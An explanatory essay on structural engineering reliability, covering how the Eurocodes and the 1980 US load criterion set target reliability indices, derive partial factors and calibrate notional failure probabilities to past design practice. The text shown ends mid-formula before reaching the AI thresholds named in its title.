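# Notional failure probabilities: how structural codes calibrate safety targets to past practice, and what this implies for AI thresholds

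## How structural codes express safety as a number

A structural design code is a set of rules for sizing the parts of a building or bridge so that they can carry the loads on them. Most European countries share the Eurocodes, ten standards numbered EN 1990 to EN 1999. The lead standard, EN 1990, covers what counts as failure, how safe a structure has to be, and how a designer shows that a design is safe enough. Its English text is *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), published by BSI, the British standards body. A table in one annex gives minimum safety levels, each corresponding to a probability of failure. For an ordinary apartment or office building, that probability is about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years.

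For a long time, engineers worked without any such figure. In the older method, working stress design, they calculated the stress that everyday loads would cause and kept it below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. The American concrete code of 1951, for example, limited the stress in steel reinforcement to half its yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently. The method is simple, but using the same fraction does not make all structures equally safe. A 1980 report from NIST, the American standards agency, compares a heavy beam-and-slab concrete roof with a thin folded-plate one under the same snow load. Much of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, which an engineer can estimate closely. Snow is far harder to predict and makes up a larger share of the load on the thin roof, so the thin roof is more likely to fail when both are designed to the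 same allowable stress.

A measure that separates the two roofs has to take in how uncertain each quantity is, as well as how large.

### Load effect, resistance and the limit state

Every strength check compares a load effect, S, with a resistance, R. The load effect (written E in EN 1990) is what the loads produce in a member, such as the bending moment in a beam or the compression in a column. The resistance is the largest load effect of that kind that the member can bear. The member is safe as long as R is greater than S, and the boundary between safety and failure is R − S = 0.

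That boundary is a limit state, a condition beyond which a structure or member no longer meets a requirement. Ultimate limit states have to do with collapse and similar failures. Serviceability limit states cover lesser troubles, such as a floor that sags enough to crack the partitions or bounces underfoot. Passing an ultimate limit state on paper need not bring a building down, because the calculation usually concerns one member failing in one way. In a redundant structure, as JCSS's *Reliability* explains, the failure of one component does not lead directly to the failure of the whole. (JCSS is the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, which maintains a model code for probabilistic design.)

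Engineers don't know R and S exactly. If they did, a safety factor barely above one would be enough for every structure (Thoft-Christensen 2007, *Papers*). Beams of the same nominal size differ in strength, and snow loads differ from one winter to the next. Engineers know this variation only from limited samples. The formulas that turn material strength into the strength of a whole member are also approximations, and can be wrong even when every input is right.

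The amount of scatter depends heavily on the material and the load. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that reliability analysts now use for European structures. The coefficient is 5 percent for the yield strength of steel, 20 percent for the strength of timber, about 5 percent for the self-weight of concrete, and 20 percent for extreme snow loads. The model that converts snow on the ground or wind in the open into a load on the structure adds an uncertainty of 26 percent.

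Engineers use probability partly because designing for the worst case can waste material. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a column that supports six floors, where some device caps the load on each floor at a known maximum. Each floor is at its maximum 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the loads change every hour. The chance that all six floors reach their maximum together at any time in fifty years is then about one in a million, so most of the material in a column sized for that event would be wasted. Many quantities, such as the strength of concrete, also have no clear worst value to design for.

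### Failure probability and the reliability index

So engineers treat R and S as random variables, each with a mean and a spread. The failure probability is the chance that the resistance turns out no greater than the load effect:

Pf = P(R − S ≤ 0) = ∫ F_R(x) f_S(x) dx

Here f_S(x) is the probability density of the load effect at x, and F_R(x) is the probability that the resistance is x or less. The integral multiplies the density of each possible load effect by the probability that the member is too weak for it, and adds up the results.

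When R and S are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the integral has a short solution. The margin R − S is then normal as well. Its mean is the difference of the two means, μR − μS, and its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index, β, is the first divided by the second:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) describe β as the number of standard deviations between the average margin and the boundary of failure. The failure probability is Pf = Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point.

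Suppose a beam has a load effect with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and a resistance with mean 200 and standard deviation 20. The margin then has mean 100 and standard deviation √(400 + 400), or 28.3. So β = 100/28.3 = 3.54, and Pf = Φ(−3.54), which is about 2 in 10,000.

On average this beam is twice as strong as it needs to be, but an engineer would learn little about its safety from that ratio alone. If better quality control halves the scatter of the resistance from 20 to 10 and both means stay the same, β rises to 4.47 and the failure probability drops to about 4 in a million. If the scatter instead doubles to 40, β falls to 2.24 and the failure probability rises above 1 in 100. The failure probabilities in these two cases differ more than three-thousandfold even though the ratio is two in both, and NIST's two roofs differ in the same way.

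In the range that matters for buildings, raising β by about 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the failure probability by a factor of ten. An index of 3.09 corresponds to a failure probability of one in a thousand, 3.72 to one in ten thousand, 4.27 to one in a hundred thousand and 4.75 to one in a million.

Real loads and strengths are seldom normal. Analysts usually model strength with a lognormal distribution, which rules out negative values, and the largest load in a period of years with a skewed distribution such as the Gumbel. They then calculate Pf another way, often with an approximation called the first-order reliability method, and convert the result back with β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf). β is then a conventional way of writing a very small probability, and no longer a number of standard deviations of R − S.

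### From a target to an ordinary design check

Few designers carry out this calculation. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) describes three levels at which engineers can decide on a design. They can weigh the costs and consequences of failure directly, calculate β and compare it with a required value, or follow a simple rule that someone else has tuned to give roughly the required β. Nearly all everyday design uses such rules. They are tuned through partial factors, which multiply loads and divide strengths to build the safety margin into the check.

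The beam shows how a code writer turns a target into a pair of factors. Suppose the target reliability, β, is 3.8. EN 1990 lets the code writer split this target between the load effect, with a weight of 0.7, and the resistance, with a weight of 0.8. The design load effect is then 0.7 × 3.8 standard deviations above its mean, or 153, and the design resistance is 0.8 × 3.8 standard deviations below its mean, or 139. The load effect has about 4 chances in 1,000 of exceeding 153, and the resistance has about 1 in 1,000 of falling below 139. To pass the check, a beam's design resistance must exceed its design load effect. This beam fails, as it should with a β of only 3.54.

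The beam needs a mean resistance of about 214 to pass, which gives it a β of 4.03. This is slightly above the target because the fixed weights must cover many combinations of scatter and are conservative for this one. Under a full calculation, a mean resistance of 207.5 would have been enough.

Designers start from characteristic values, which are cautious figures they can look up, rather than from means and standard deviations. For a strength, this is commonly the value that 95 percent of specimens exceed, which is 167 for the original beam. Suppose that the code similarly defines the load effect as the value with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, which is 133. Dividing 153 by 133 gives a load factor of 1.15, and dividing 167 by 139 gives a resistance factor of 1.20. The designer multiplies 133 by 1.15 to get a load effect of 153, and divides 167 by 1.20 to get a strength of 139. Because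 the load effect is greater than the strength, the designer chooses a bigger beam, without having calculated any probabilities.

Under the Eurocodes, a designer normally multiplies permanent loads, such as self-weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as snow, wind and people, by 1.50. The strength of concrete is divided by 1.5 and that of reinforcing bars by 1.15. Structural steel has a factor of 1.0, but its characteristic strength is already so low that, on Köhler and colleagues' figures, only about one specimen in 10,000 falls below it. American codes multiply loads by load factors and resistance by a factor below one. A typical combination from the 1980 report is 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the load from occupancy. NIST stressed that the reliability work behind such numbers was research for the committees that write standards, and that designers would only apply the factors.

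A short list of factors cannot hit the target in every design. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's research centre, JRC, found that designs with the factors 1.35 and 1.50 meet a β of 3.8 on average, with sufficient accuracy, as quoted in slides by the chair of the committee responsible for the standard (Formichi 2025, *EN 1990 Eurocode*). Köhler and colleagues tested this on 810 design cases that covered the main materials and loads. The weighted average was 3.74 under the most demanding of the three load-combination rules open to European countries, and 3.51 and 3.48 under the other two. Individual cases under the first rule ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from a failure probability of 8 in 1,000 to one of 3 in a million. Much of this spread comes from applying a single factor of 1.50 to wind, snow and occupancy, whose uncertainties differ. *Lifetime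 and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, which uses its own probability models, found averages generally above the target, again with a large scatter. The 3.8 is therefore the middle of a wide range, and that middle depends on the analyst's assumptions.

### The target values in EN 1990

A failure probability needs a stated period, because a building that stands for longer is exposed to more storms and heavy snowfalls. EN 1990 therefore lists minimum values of β in two columns, one for a single year and one for fifty years, a common design life for buildings. Each row covers a different severity of failure consequences. The probabilities below are calculated from Pf = Φ(−β).

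| Consequences of failure | Examples | β, 50 years | Pf, 50 years | β, 1 year | Pf, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm storage | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in a million | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |

The middle row applies to ordinary buildings. If the load effect in the worked example were the largest in fifty years, the beam's failure probability of 2 in 10,000 would be nearly three times the target probability. Serviceability targets are much less strict. Where the damage is irreversible, the fifty-year target is a reliability index of 1.5, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100.

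The two columns express roughly the same requirement. An annual failure probability of 1.3 in a million adds up to 6.5 in 100,000 over fifty years, close to the 7 in the table. But this sum treats the years as independent, and de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, object that only part of the uncertainty is renewed each year. Traffic and weather change, while the bridge's strength and self-weight carry over from one year to the next. A weak bridge is likely to show it early, and one that has survived for ten years is probably not weak. In their calculation for a concrete bridge with a fifty-year β of 3.8, without deterioration or growth in traffic, the risk was highest in the first year, and the annual β was lower than the 4.7 in the table.

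JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a one-year β of 4.2, compared with 4.7 in EN 1990, for the most common design situation, which includes offices and apartment buildings. The lower target allows about ten times the annual failure probability.

BSI will withdraw the 2002 edition in Britain, along with the rest of the first generation of Eurocodes, on 30 March 2028. Until then, the first generation remains the applicable standard there. The second generation also leaves the choice of target to national authorities, and Formichi's slides still show 3.8 as the "central" reference value.

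The targets apply to individual members, such as a beam or column, rather than to whole buildings, and a note in EN 1990 describes the probabilities as notional. Because the probabilities cover a set period, they can look like a forecast that about seven of every 100,000 office blocks that just meet the minimum will fail within fifty years.

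## What a notional failure probability means

CEN, the European standards committee that wrote EN 1990, warns against reading the failure probability as a forecast. A note in Annex C of CEN's *Eurocode* (2002) calls the probability and its reliability index "only notional values" that need not match actual failure rates. Code writers use them to calibrate rules and to compare the reliability of structures. One reason the annex gives for the mismatch is that actual failure rates depend heavily on human error, which design with partial factors does not consider.

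A notional failure probability is therefore one that engineers calculate under agreed modelling conventions so that they can compare designs. The note belongs to the first generation of Eurocodes. In the second generation, which BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2023) brings into British use, Annex C has a new title, "Reliability analysis and code calibration".

Human error explains only part of the gap between the calculated failure probability and a real failure rate. Most of the other causes would remain even if nobody made mistakes.

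### Why the calculation does not predict a failure rate

With normal distributions, the beam from the worked example had a β of 3.54 and a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. Suppose an analyst keeps the same means and standard deviations but assumes that the load effect and the resistance are both lognormal. The difference of their logarithms, ln R − ln S, is then normal, and the index becomes

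β = [ln(μR/μS) + ½ ln((1 + VS²)/(1 + VR²))] / √(ln(1 + VR²) + ln(1 + VS²))

Here μR/μS is 2, and the coefficients of variation VR and VS are 0.1 and 0.2. The numerator is 0.708 and the denominator is 0.222, so β falls to 3.19. The failure probability rises to about 7 in 10,000, 3.5 times the first answer, for the same beam and data.

Other common pairings move the result further.

| Resistance | Load effect | β | Failure probability |
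|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Normal | 3.73 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | Normal | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal | Lognormal | 3.19 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal | Gumbel | 2.89 | 19 in 10,000 |

The distributions differ mainly in their tails, the ranges of very rare values. The load effect with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded is 133 under the normal distribution, 136 under the lognormal and 137 under the Gumbel, and few sets of measurements would be enough to distinguish these values. The load effect with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded is 174, 205 and 235 respectively. Failure of this beam depends on loads and strengths in this rarer range, where hardly anyone has observations.

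More data would help only slowly. *Annex D* of the JCSS model code, which covers how to interpret probabilities, notes that determining the type of distribution takes an unrealistic amount of data, yet the results can be very sensitive to which type is used. Climate, materials and building use would also have to stay the same while engineers collected the data.

The first row of the table is close to the convention behind the targets in EN 1990. CEN reports that the calculations usually took strengths as lognormal or Weibull, and variable loads as normal "for simplicity", although extreme value distributions would be more appropriate. Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel, which is an extreme value distribution, makes this beam's failure probability about twenty times as high.

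Engineers also have to judge how wrong their formulas may be. Ditlevsen and Madsen's textbook *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005) uses steel columns as an example. In 112 detailed calculations for columns of different shapes and steel grades, all with the same slight initial bend, the calculated strengths still varied widely around any single design curve. Most laboratory tests came within 5 percent of the detailed calculations. But a column's strength in a building also depends on how firmly the structure holds its ends. Engineers usually settle that with simple assumptions, and Ditlevsen and Madsen say the resulting uncertainty is often larger than the uncertainty about the curve.

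An analyst accounts for such doubts by adding scatter to the model, and how much to add is partly a matter of opinion. If one analyst thinks the error in the example beam's strength formula has a standard deviation of 10, β drops from 3.54 to 3.33. If a colleague thinks 20 is more realistic, β drops to 2.89 instead. The colleague's failure probability is four and a half times as high, though neither analyst has any new information about the beam.

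The calculation also covers only part of a building. CEN's requirements apply to members, and in everyday design, engineers check safety at one cross-section at a time, as Köhler (2025) points out in *Structural Safety Criteria*, a set of lecture slides for a JCSS course. Suppose a roof hangs from ten members, each with a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, and falls if any one of them breaks. If the members fail independently, the roof's failure probability is about 7 in 10,000. If they are all weak or all strong together, it stays near 7 in 100,000. A redundant frame's failure probability may be far lower than that of one member. JCSS defines its own targets for the whole structural system or, as an approximation, for its dominant failure mode, and advises a higher reliability target where several failure modes matter equally.

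"Failure" does not have to mean collapse, even for a single member. Ditlevsen and Madsen call the word a label for whatever adverse event the analyst has defined, which may be a collapse or a displacement above some threshold. Someone who counts collapses is counting different events from the ones in the calculation.

The JCSS targets also hold only for structures "as designed (not as built)", and they do not cover failures from human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. The JCSS safety requirement combines a target probability with assumptions about quality assurance, such as supervision of design and construction. Quality assurance is there to prevent gross errors, which are serious mistakes in design, construction or use that lie outside the random variation in the calculation. The target probability holds only if those assumptions do. If a contractor leaves out half the reinforcement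 in the example beam, the figure of 2 in 10,000 still describes the beam on the drawings but is little guide to the one that was built.

Some engineers have wanted to report the two parts separately. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, a reaction to proposals for merging judgements about gross errors into reliability results, argues for expressing safety as two numbers, the theoretical failure probability, which disregards gross errors, and a measure of how prone the structure is to them. Codes publish a target only for the first. Three decades after reliability targets entered the codes, structural design still treated quality assurance and reliability analysis separately, according to *Reliability based structural design* (2014) by Ton Vrouwenvelder, who was president of JCSS when it issued its model code.

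### Why codes fix the conventions

If the choice of distribution can change the calculated failure probability twentyfold, two analysts can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a design. Ditlevsen and Madsen compare the problem to strength tests on materials. The measured strength of concrete depends on the shape of the specimen and the speed of loading, so laboratories agreed on standard tests and compare only results from the same test. Failure probabilities also need to be calculated by a standard method and compared only with others calculated the same way. Ideally, all reasonable models of a structure would give roughly the same probability, but this is harder to achieve for smaller probabilities.

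JCSS therefore asks analysts to calculate the failure probability with standardised distribution types and a standardised treatment of model and statistical uncertainty. An analyst who has reason to use another distribution must test it against a representative set of observations. JCSS also requires that approximate methods overstate β by no more than 5 percent of the target. At a target of 3.8, that allows an error of 0.19, enough to understate the failure probability by about half.

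Without a common convention, national targets in the 1980s varied widely. In the workshop slides *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, Vrouwenvelder (2023) dates the first formal targets in codes to after 1985, following some fifteen years of research. The slides list values published around that time: 3.0 in the United States, 3.3 in Belgium, 3.6 in the Netherlands, above 4 in Britain, 4.2 in Scandinavia and 4.7 in Germany. Converted into probabilities, the American value is about 1 in 1,000 and the German one about 1 in a million.

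Part of that thousandfold gap comes from comparing values for different periods. The German 4.7 is for one year; the corresponding value for fifty years is 3.8. If the American 3.0 is also a fifty-year value, the reading that narrows the gap most, the American failure probability is still almost nineteen times the German one.

Changing only the distributions moved the example beam's β from 3.73 to 2.89, which is more than the distance between 3.8 and 3.0, so the published targets do not show that American buildings were nineteen times as likely to fail. The two countries' buildings may have differed in safety, or only the methods of calculation may have differed. To compare the codes, an analyst would have to design the same structures under both and calculate β for all of them with one set of assumptions.

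There is also no simple conversion from one convention to another. Suppose a second beam carries mostly its own weight, so that its load effect has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of only 5, and its resistance has a mean of 173 and a standard deviation of 20. With normal distributions, its β is 3.54, the same as the first beam's. With lognormal distributions, the first beam has a β of 3.19 and the second a β of 4.32, which makes the first about ninety times as likely to fail. A code writer who wanted equal safety would leave both beams alone under the normal convention, but would strengthen the first or slim down the second under the lognormal one.

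*Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (Ditlevsen, 1997) describes this as a general difficulty: a level of reliability that is constant in one probabilistic format is not constant in another. Ditlevsen saw only a pragmatic solution, which was to standardise one format and use it to define equal reliability. I think this weakens the usual defence of notional values, that they are unreliable as absolute numbers but sound for comparison. They are sound for comparing similar structures, but a comparison between a snow-loaded roof and a heavy concrete floor depends partly on which format was standardised.

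### What kind of probability it is

Engineers have argued for more than fifty years about what these probabilities mean. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) calls the question a "philosophical conundrum". The simplest interpretation is that the number is a frequency. If N similar structures each fail at a rate of p per year, about p × T × N of them should fail in T years. JCSS rejects this interpretation for structural design because the data are nearly always too scarce and too generic. It accepts a conditional version, that the structure would fail at the calculated rate if the assumed distributions were true. This is correct, but it does not establish whether the distributions are true.

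JCSS describes the view at the other extreme, which treats the number as a purely operational index. On this view, probabilistic design is a formal procedure that gives, on average, the same designs as the earlier successful rules, but spreads safety more evenly among them. The probabilities themselves have no meaning, so a code that assumed larger standard deviations and allowed correspondingly larger failure probabilities would be fully equivalent.

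A number of this kind can still justify some decisions. If a committee finds a reliability index β of 2.4 for one type of roof and 4.5 for another, under the same convention, it has a reason to move material from the second to the first, even without knowing how often either type collapses. But the committee cannot judge from the index whether both types are too weak. For that it needs other evidence, such as long experience with roofs of that kind.

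The operational reading fails altogether when an owner weighs cost against risk, because that decision needs a probability that means something outside the convention. Suppose that the failure of the example beam would cost 10 million euros, and that a stronger beam, which removes nearly all the risk, costs 5,000 euros more. The expected loss is about 2,000 euros with normal distributions, which does not justify buying the stronger beam, but about 19,000 euros with a lognormal strength and a Gumbel load, which clearly does.

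Ditlevsen found that the cost of failure that makes a given target optimal can differ by several orders of magnitude between two about equally justifiable formats. Ditlevsen proposed that the code prescribe formal costs of failure along with the format. This restores consistency, but the prescribed cost is no longer an estimate of the actual cost of a collapse.

JCSS gives up the operational reading for similar reasons. Engineers want to update their distributions when new measurements arrive and use the results to find economical targets, and neither makes sense if the probabilities have no real meaning. JCSS adopts a Bayesian reading, in which a probability is a degree of belief given what is known. The beliefs in its model code are those of a large group of experts, and they must not contradict the available data.

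On this reading the number describes the engineer's knowledge as much as the structure. Suppose an inspector measures the example beam and finds a mean resistance of 190 instead of the expected 200, but the measurements cut the standard deviation from 20 to 5. β rises from 3.54 to 4.37, and the failure probability falls from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in a million. The beam has not changed, but its calculated reliability has risen because the reduction in uncertainty outweighs the lower mean. Ditlevsen and Madsen draw attention to this effect, and Vrouwenvelder shows a similar one for a steel structure with a fatigue crack. An inspection in year ten first raises β by reducing the uncertainty, but some years later β falls below its original course because the crack was larger than hoped.

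Köhler concludes that a reliability requirement is relative to the simplified, generalised picture of a structure that the code uses. This makes the requirement hard to apply to old structures. For example, an engineer who reassesses a corroded bridge with site measurements and a detailed model is no longer using the code's simplified picture, and so cannot easily compare the result with a target based on it.

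Some engineers say "nominal" instead of "notional". Vrouwenvelder and colleagues explain that engineers use both words to stress that the value is conditional on a model and on the available observations. They describe probabilistic methods as a kind of book-keeping, which keeps the probabilities of different outcomes consistent with the models and the evidence. These methods cannot correct errors in the models or the evidence themselves.

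JCSS claims more than consistency. It expects carefully estimated probabilities to be correct when averaged over many decisions, as long as the judgements in them are not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it regards calibration to common practice as an adequate way to ensure this. It does not expect each probability to predict an observable frequency.

That last step is doubtful, because calibration can hide a mistake without correcting it. Suppose the experts underestimate every load. The calculated reliability of existing buildings is then too high, and a target taken from those buildings is too high by a similar amount. New buildings designed to that target will be much like the old ones, so the error does little harm in ordinary design. But the probabilities are still wrong, and only a count of real failures could show whether the experts were too optimistic.

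### Hocus pocus or objective modelling

A sceptic may wonder whether the mathematics adds anything if the inputs are partly opinion and the output cannot be checked in any single case. Ditlevsen raised this doubt in the title of a 1988 report, *Uncertainty and Structural Reliability Hocus Pocus or Objective Modelling*. His textbook with Madsen gives a largely pragmatic answer. A system for expressing judgements can start fairly arbitrary and become more objective as people use it, find its faults and revise it. School grades are one of the book's examples. Adding up marks for different abilities is hard to defend as science, but grades carry useful information, and schools change the grading rules when they work badly.

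Ditlevsen and Madsen also describe how to test a method of judgement when no single case repeats. In their example, a physicist receives a series of dice, each loaded differently, and examines the physical properties of each one. Each die is thrown only once, and the physicist states the probability of a six before learning the result. Nobody can check any one of these probabilities from a single throw. But the share of sixes over all the dice should approach the average of the stated probabilities, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n) after n dice. If it does not, the physicist should change the method. Ditlevsen and Madsen call this the long run revision principle.

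The test works within a few hundred throws for dice, but it is very slow for buildings. Among 100,000 independent beams that just meet the fifty-year target of 3.8, the calculation gives about 7 failures in fifty years, and chance alone would often produce anything from 4 to 10. If the method put the probability at half its true value, about 14 beams would fail, so even a record this large would only just expose the error. Investigators would first have to remove every failure caused by a gross error and decide which of the rest match the calculated limit state. The long run revision principle therefore gives engineers a sound reason to revise a method that fails the test, but much less reason to trust a small probability that nobody has been able to test.

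The better argument for the probabilistic method is that the alternatives need the same judgements. In the preface to its model code, JCSS makes this argument to engineers who would keep the traditional rules because data are too scarce for probabilities. An engineer who picks a safety factor of 1.5 has to rely on the same scarce data. The probabilistic method at least requires its users to write down how uncertain they think each load and strength is, so that others can object.

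This is a good reason to use probabilities to organize what engineers know and to find structures that old rules treated too strictly or too leniently, but it does not show that a target of 3.8 is safe enough. Köhler himself defends the present system by its results, arguing that people perceive the structures as safe and that the structures are efficient enough. In 1997, Ditlevsen thought calibrating to existing design practice was the only practicable and politically reasonable way to choose a target.

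## How a target is read off existing designs

Calibration to past practice begins with structures that engineers already accept. An analyst takes members that just satisfy the current rules and calculates β for each. A committee then adopts a representative value as the target reliability and chooses partial factors that bring new designs close to it. The main alternative is to derive the target by balancing the cost of extra strength against the expected cost of failure, but that requires failure probabilities that are valid outside the convention used to calculate them.

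*Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*, published in 1980 by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), sets out the whole procedure with its data. The two snow-loaded roofs come from this report. Bruce Ellingwood of the Bureau wrote it with three university engineers, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell.

In the 1970s the American committees for steel, concrete and other materials were moving towards probabilistic design separately, and each might have written its own load requirements. Most buildings mix materials, so a designer who put a concrete slab on a steel frame could have faced two incompatible sets of loads for one building. To avoid this problem, which Ellingwood later described in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the team looked for a single set of load factors for the national load standard, A58. Each material committee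 would still choose its own resistance factors.

### Statistics for loads and strengths

To calculate β for existing designs, the team needed the mean and scatter of every load and every kind of member strength. They expressed each mean as a ratio to the nominal value, the figure a designer looks up in the code or calculates from it. For loads that vary over time, they used the largest value in fifty years.

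| Quantity | Mean divided by nominal value | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load (self-weight and fixtures) | 1.05 | 10% |
| Occupancy load, 1980 nominal value | 1.00 | 25% |
| Snow load | 0.82 | 26% |
| Wind load | 0.78 | 37% |
| Steel beam in bending | 1.07 | 13% |
| Concrete beam in shear, no shear reinforcement | 0.93 | 21% |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship, central load | 5.3 | 18% |

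The row for steel beams combines three sources of error. In tests, beams were on average 1.02 times as strong as the formula predicted, with a scatter of 6 percent. The steel itself was on average 1.05 times as strong as specified, with a scatter of 10 percent. The dimensions of the cross-section matched the specification on average, with a scatter of 5 percent. Multiplying the three means gives a combined mean of 1.07, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared scatters gives a combined scatter of 13 percent.

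Most of the ratios in the table are close to one. The brick wall is the exception, because masonry designers used nominal strengths less than a fifth of the average wall's actual strength.

Where data were scarce, the team estimated the scatter from the range that experience suggested would contain about 95 percent of the values. They also left out newer models of loads and materials, even promising ones, that other engineers had not yet thoroughly validated. The National Bureau of Standards described the result as, in a sense, a consensus of the specialists who had published on these subjects. Any β calculated from the table therefore depends on what those specialists believed in 1979, as well as on how engineers were building.

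### The reliability of designs under the 1979 rules

For example, a steel roof beam with a nominal dead load effect of 100 and a nominal snow load effect of 200 needed a nominal resistance of 500, because the steel rules of the time amounted to a safety factor of 5/3 on the sum. With the ratios in the table, its mean resistance is 535, with a standard deviation of 70. The mean dead load effect is 105, with a standard deviation of 10.5, and the mean snow load effect is 164, with a standard deviation of 43.

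The average margin is 535 − 105 − 164 = 266, with a standard deviation of about 82. If every quantity followed a normal distribution, β would be 266/82, or about 3.2. The team instead used a lognormal distribution for strength and an extreme value distribution with a heavy upper tail for the snow load, and obtained 2.8 for a typical beam of this kind.

This calculation uses 1979 statistics to convert the old safety factor of 5/3 into a reliability index of 2.8. It involves no judgement about whether 2.8 is enough.

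For beams that carry several variable loads, the team also had to assume how the loads combine, because the heaviest snow and the strongest wind in fifty years will rarely occur together. They used Turkstra's rule, which takes one load at its fifty-year maximum and the others at their ordinary values. A more sophisticated model was available, but it required data on how often each load changes and how often it is absent. Little such data existed, and the results were sensitive to the guesses used instead.

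The team repeated the calculation for members of steel, aluminium, concrete, masonry and glued timber. Under gravity loads (dead load plus either occupancy or snow load), representative values of β were 2.5 to 2.9 for steel beams, 2.8 to 3.1 for concrete beams and 2.1 to 2.6 for glued timber beams. A typical concrete column had a β of 3.4, but a concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement had a β of 2.0 for shear failure.

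Masonry was far outside this range. A typical brick wall had a β of 7.4 if built under inspection and 4.7 without inspection. β fell to about 3 when the load was as far off-centre as the rules allowed.

Across all materials and loads, engineers had accepted existing designs with reliability indices from 1.5 for some metal tension members to over 7 for some masonry walls. Taken literally, these indices mean that about one in fifteen of the least reliable members would fail within fifty years, and about one in a trillion of the most reliable.

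### Choosing representative values

Existing practice therefore supported a wide range of targets. The committee could have justified a target of 1.5, the value for the weakest accepted member, by treating every accepted design as safe enough. Refusing to let any member become less safe would have required a target above 7.

The team looked instead at the most common cases. Many beams and columns had a β between 2.5 and 3.0 under gravity loads or gravity loads with wind. These load combinations governed design in much of the United States, and engineers generally agreed that the resulting structures were satisfactory. The team chose its targets on this basis, each for a fifty-year period.

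| Loads | Typical β in 1979 designs | Target β | Corresponding failure probability | Resulting factored load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity only | 2.5 to 3.1 for steel and concrete beams | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 1.2D + 1.6L, or 1.2D + 1.6S |
| Gravity and wind | Close to 2 where wind dominates, higher elsewhere | 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L |
| Gravity and earthquake | 1.5 to 2.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 25 | 1.2D + 1.5E + 0.5L |

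Here D is the dead load, L the occupancy load, S snow, W wind and E earthquake.

The National Bureau of Standards said that the new rules should, overall, produce essentially the same designs as accepted practice, because committees change codes cautiously. The rules were meant to improve on that practice by making reliability more uniform within each code. The targets required slightly more safety than existing practice where snow, wind or occupancy made up most of the load, and slightly less where dead load did.

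The team let the target vary by material. For masonry walls, they fitted factors to β targets between 5.0 and 7.5, close to what the walls already had. For bolts and welds, they gave examples with a β of 4.0 to 4.5, because a connection failure is serious and a stronger connection costs little.

For shear in concrete beams, however, the team set a target above the existing values. Beams with shear reinforcement had a β of 1.9 to 2.4, but the report's illustrative resistance factors were based on a target of 3.5, because beams fail in shear with little warning. So the team was willing to treat a low β as a weakness in the rules, even where the rules were in everyday use.

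### Why wind and earthquake kept lower targets

The values for wind and earthquake were low because the older codes let designers raise the allowable stress by a third, or count only three quarters of the total factored load, when either of these loads acted together with gravity loads. These rules were a rough allowance for the fact that the maximum loads seldom coincide. They made the calculated reliability of structures noticeably lower against wind than against gravity, and lower still against earthquakes. A typical steel beam had a β of 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles when earthquake loads dominated.

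The team suspected that part of this gap was an artefact of the calculation, which ignores the help that cladding and partitions give a real building in resisting wind. Wind and earthquakes also load a whole frame, so a strong member can relieve a weak one, whereas an overloaded floor may bear on only a few beams. The team could not quantify most of this implicit safety, which a structure has but the calculation does not count. The lower reliability did not seem to cause problems in structures, so the team carried it over into the targets.

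They also set out four ways in which the profession could respond:

- show by analysis or tests that the simplified wind and earthquake calculations are conservative, so that structures are safer than they appear
- show that the safety level for gravity loads is higher than it needs to be
- explain why a lower level is appropriate for wind and earthquake
- raise the wind and earthquake loads, or their factors, until the reliability is similar to that for gravity loads

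The team thought there were arguments for and against all four and left the choice to a debate across the profession.

The first of these responses is based on the view that the gap is mostly an error in the model. The other three are based on the view that the gap is real, but they differ in what to do about it. The calculated values of β are equally consistent with all four, so more calculations of the same kind could not have shown which response was right.

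The lack of reported problems is also weaker evidence for earthquakes than for ordinary floor loads. An office floor carries people and furniture every working day, but a building in Boston can stand for decades without experiencing a strong earthquake. NIST's later history reports that investigations after natural disasters, including Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, exposed deficiencies in the codes' safety provisions. Those deficiencies may not have concerned the load factors, but they make it harder to treat a lack of reported problems as proof that the rules for natural hazards were sound.

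The team showed the same caution in a smaller decision, about wind that lifts a structure against its own weight. They found that a β of 2.5 would require a wind factor of 1.5, which was more conservative than existing practice, so they calculated with a β of 2.0 and recommended a factor of 1.3.

### From targets to load factors

With a target in hand, an analyst can calculate the exact resistance that any given member needs, which a rule with fixed factors can only approximate. Ellingwood's team looked for the factors with the smallest total error, which they measured as

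I = Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ* − Rᵢ)²

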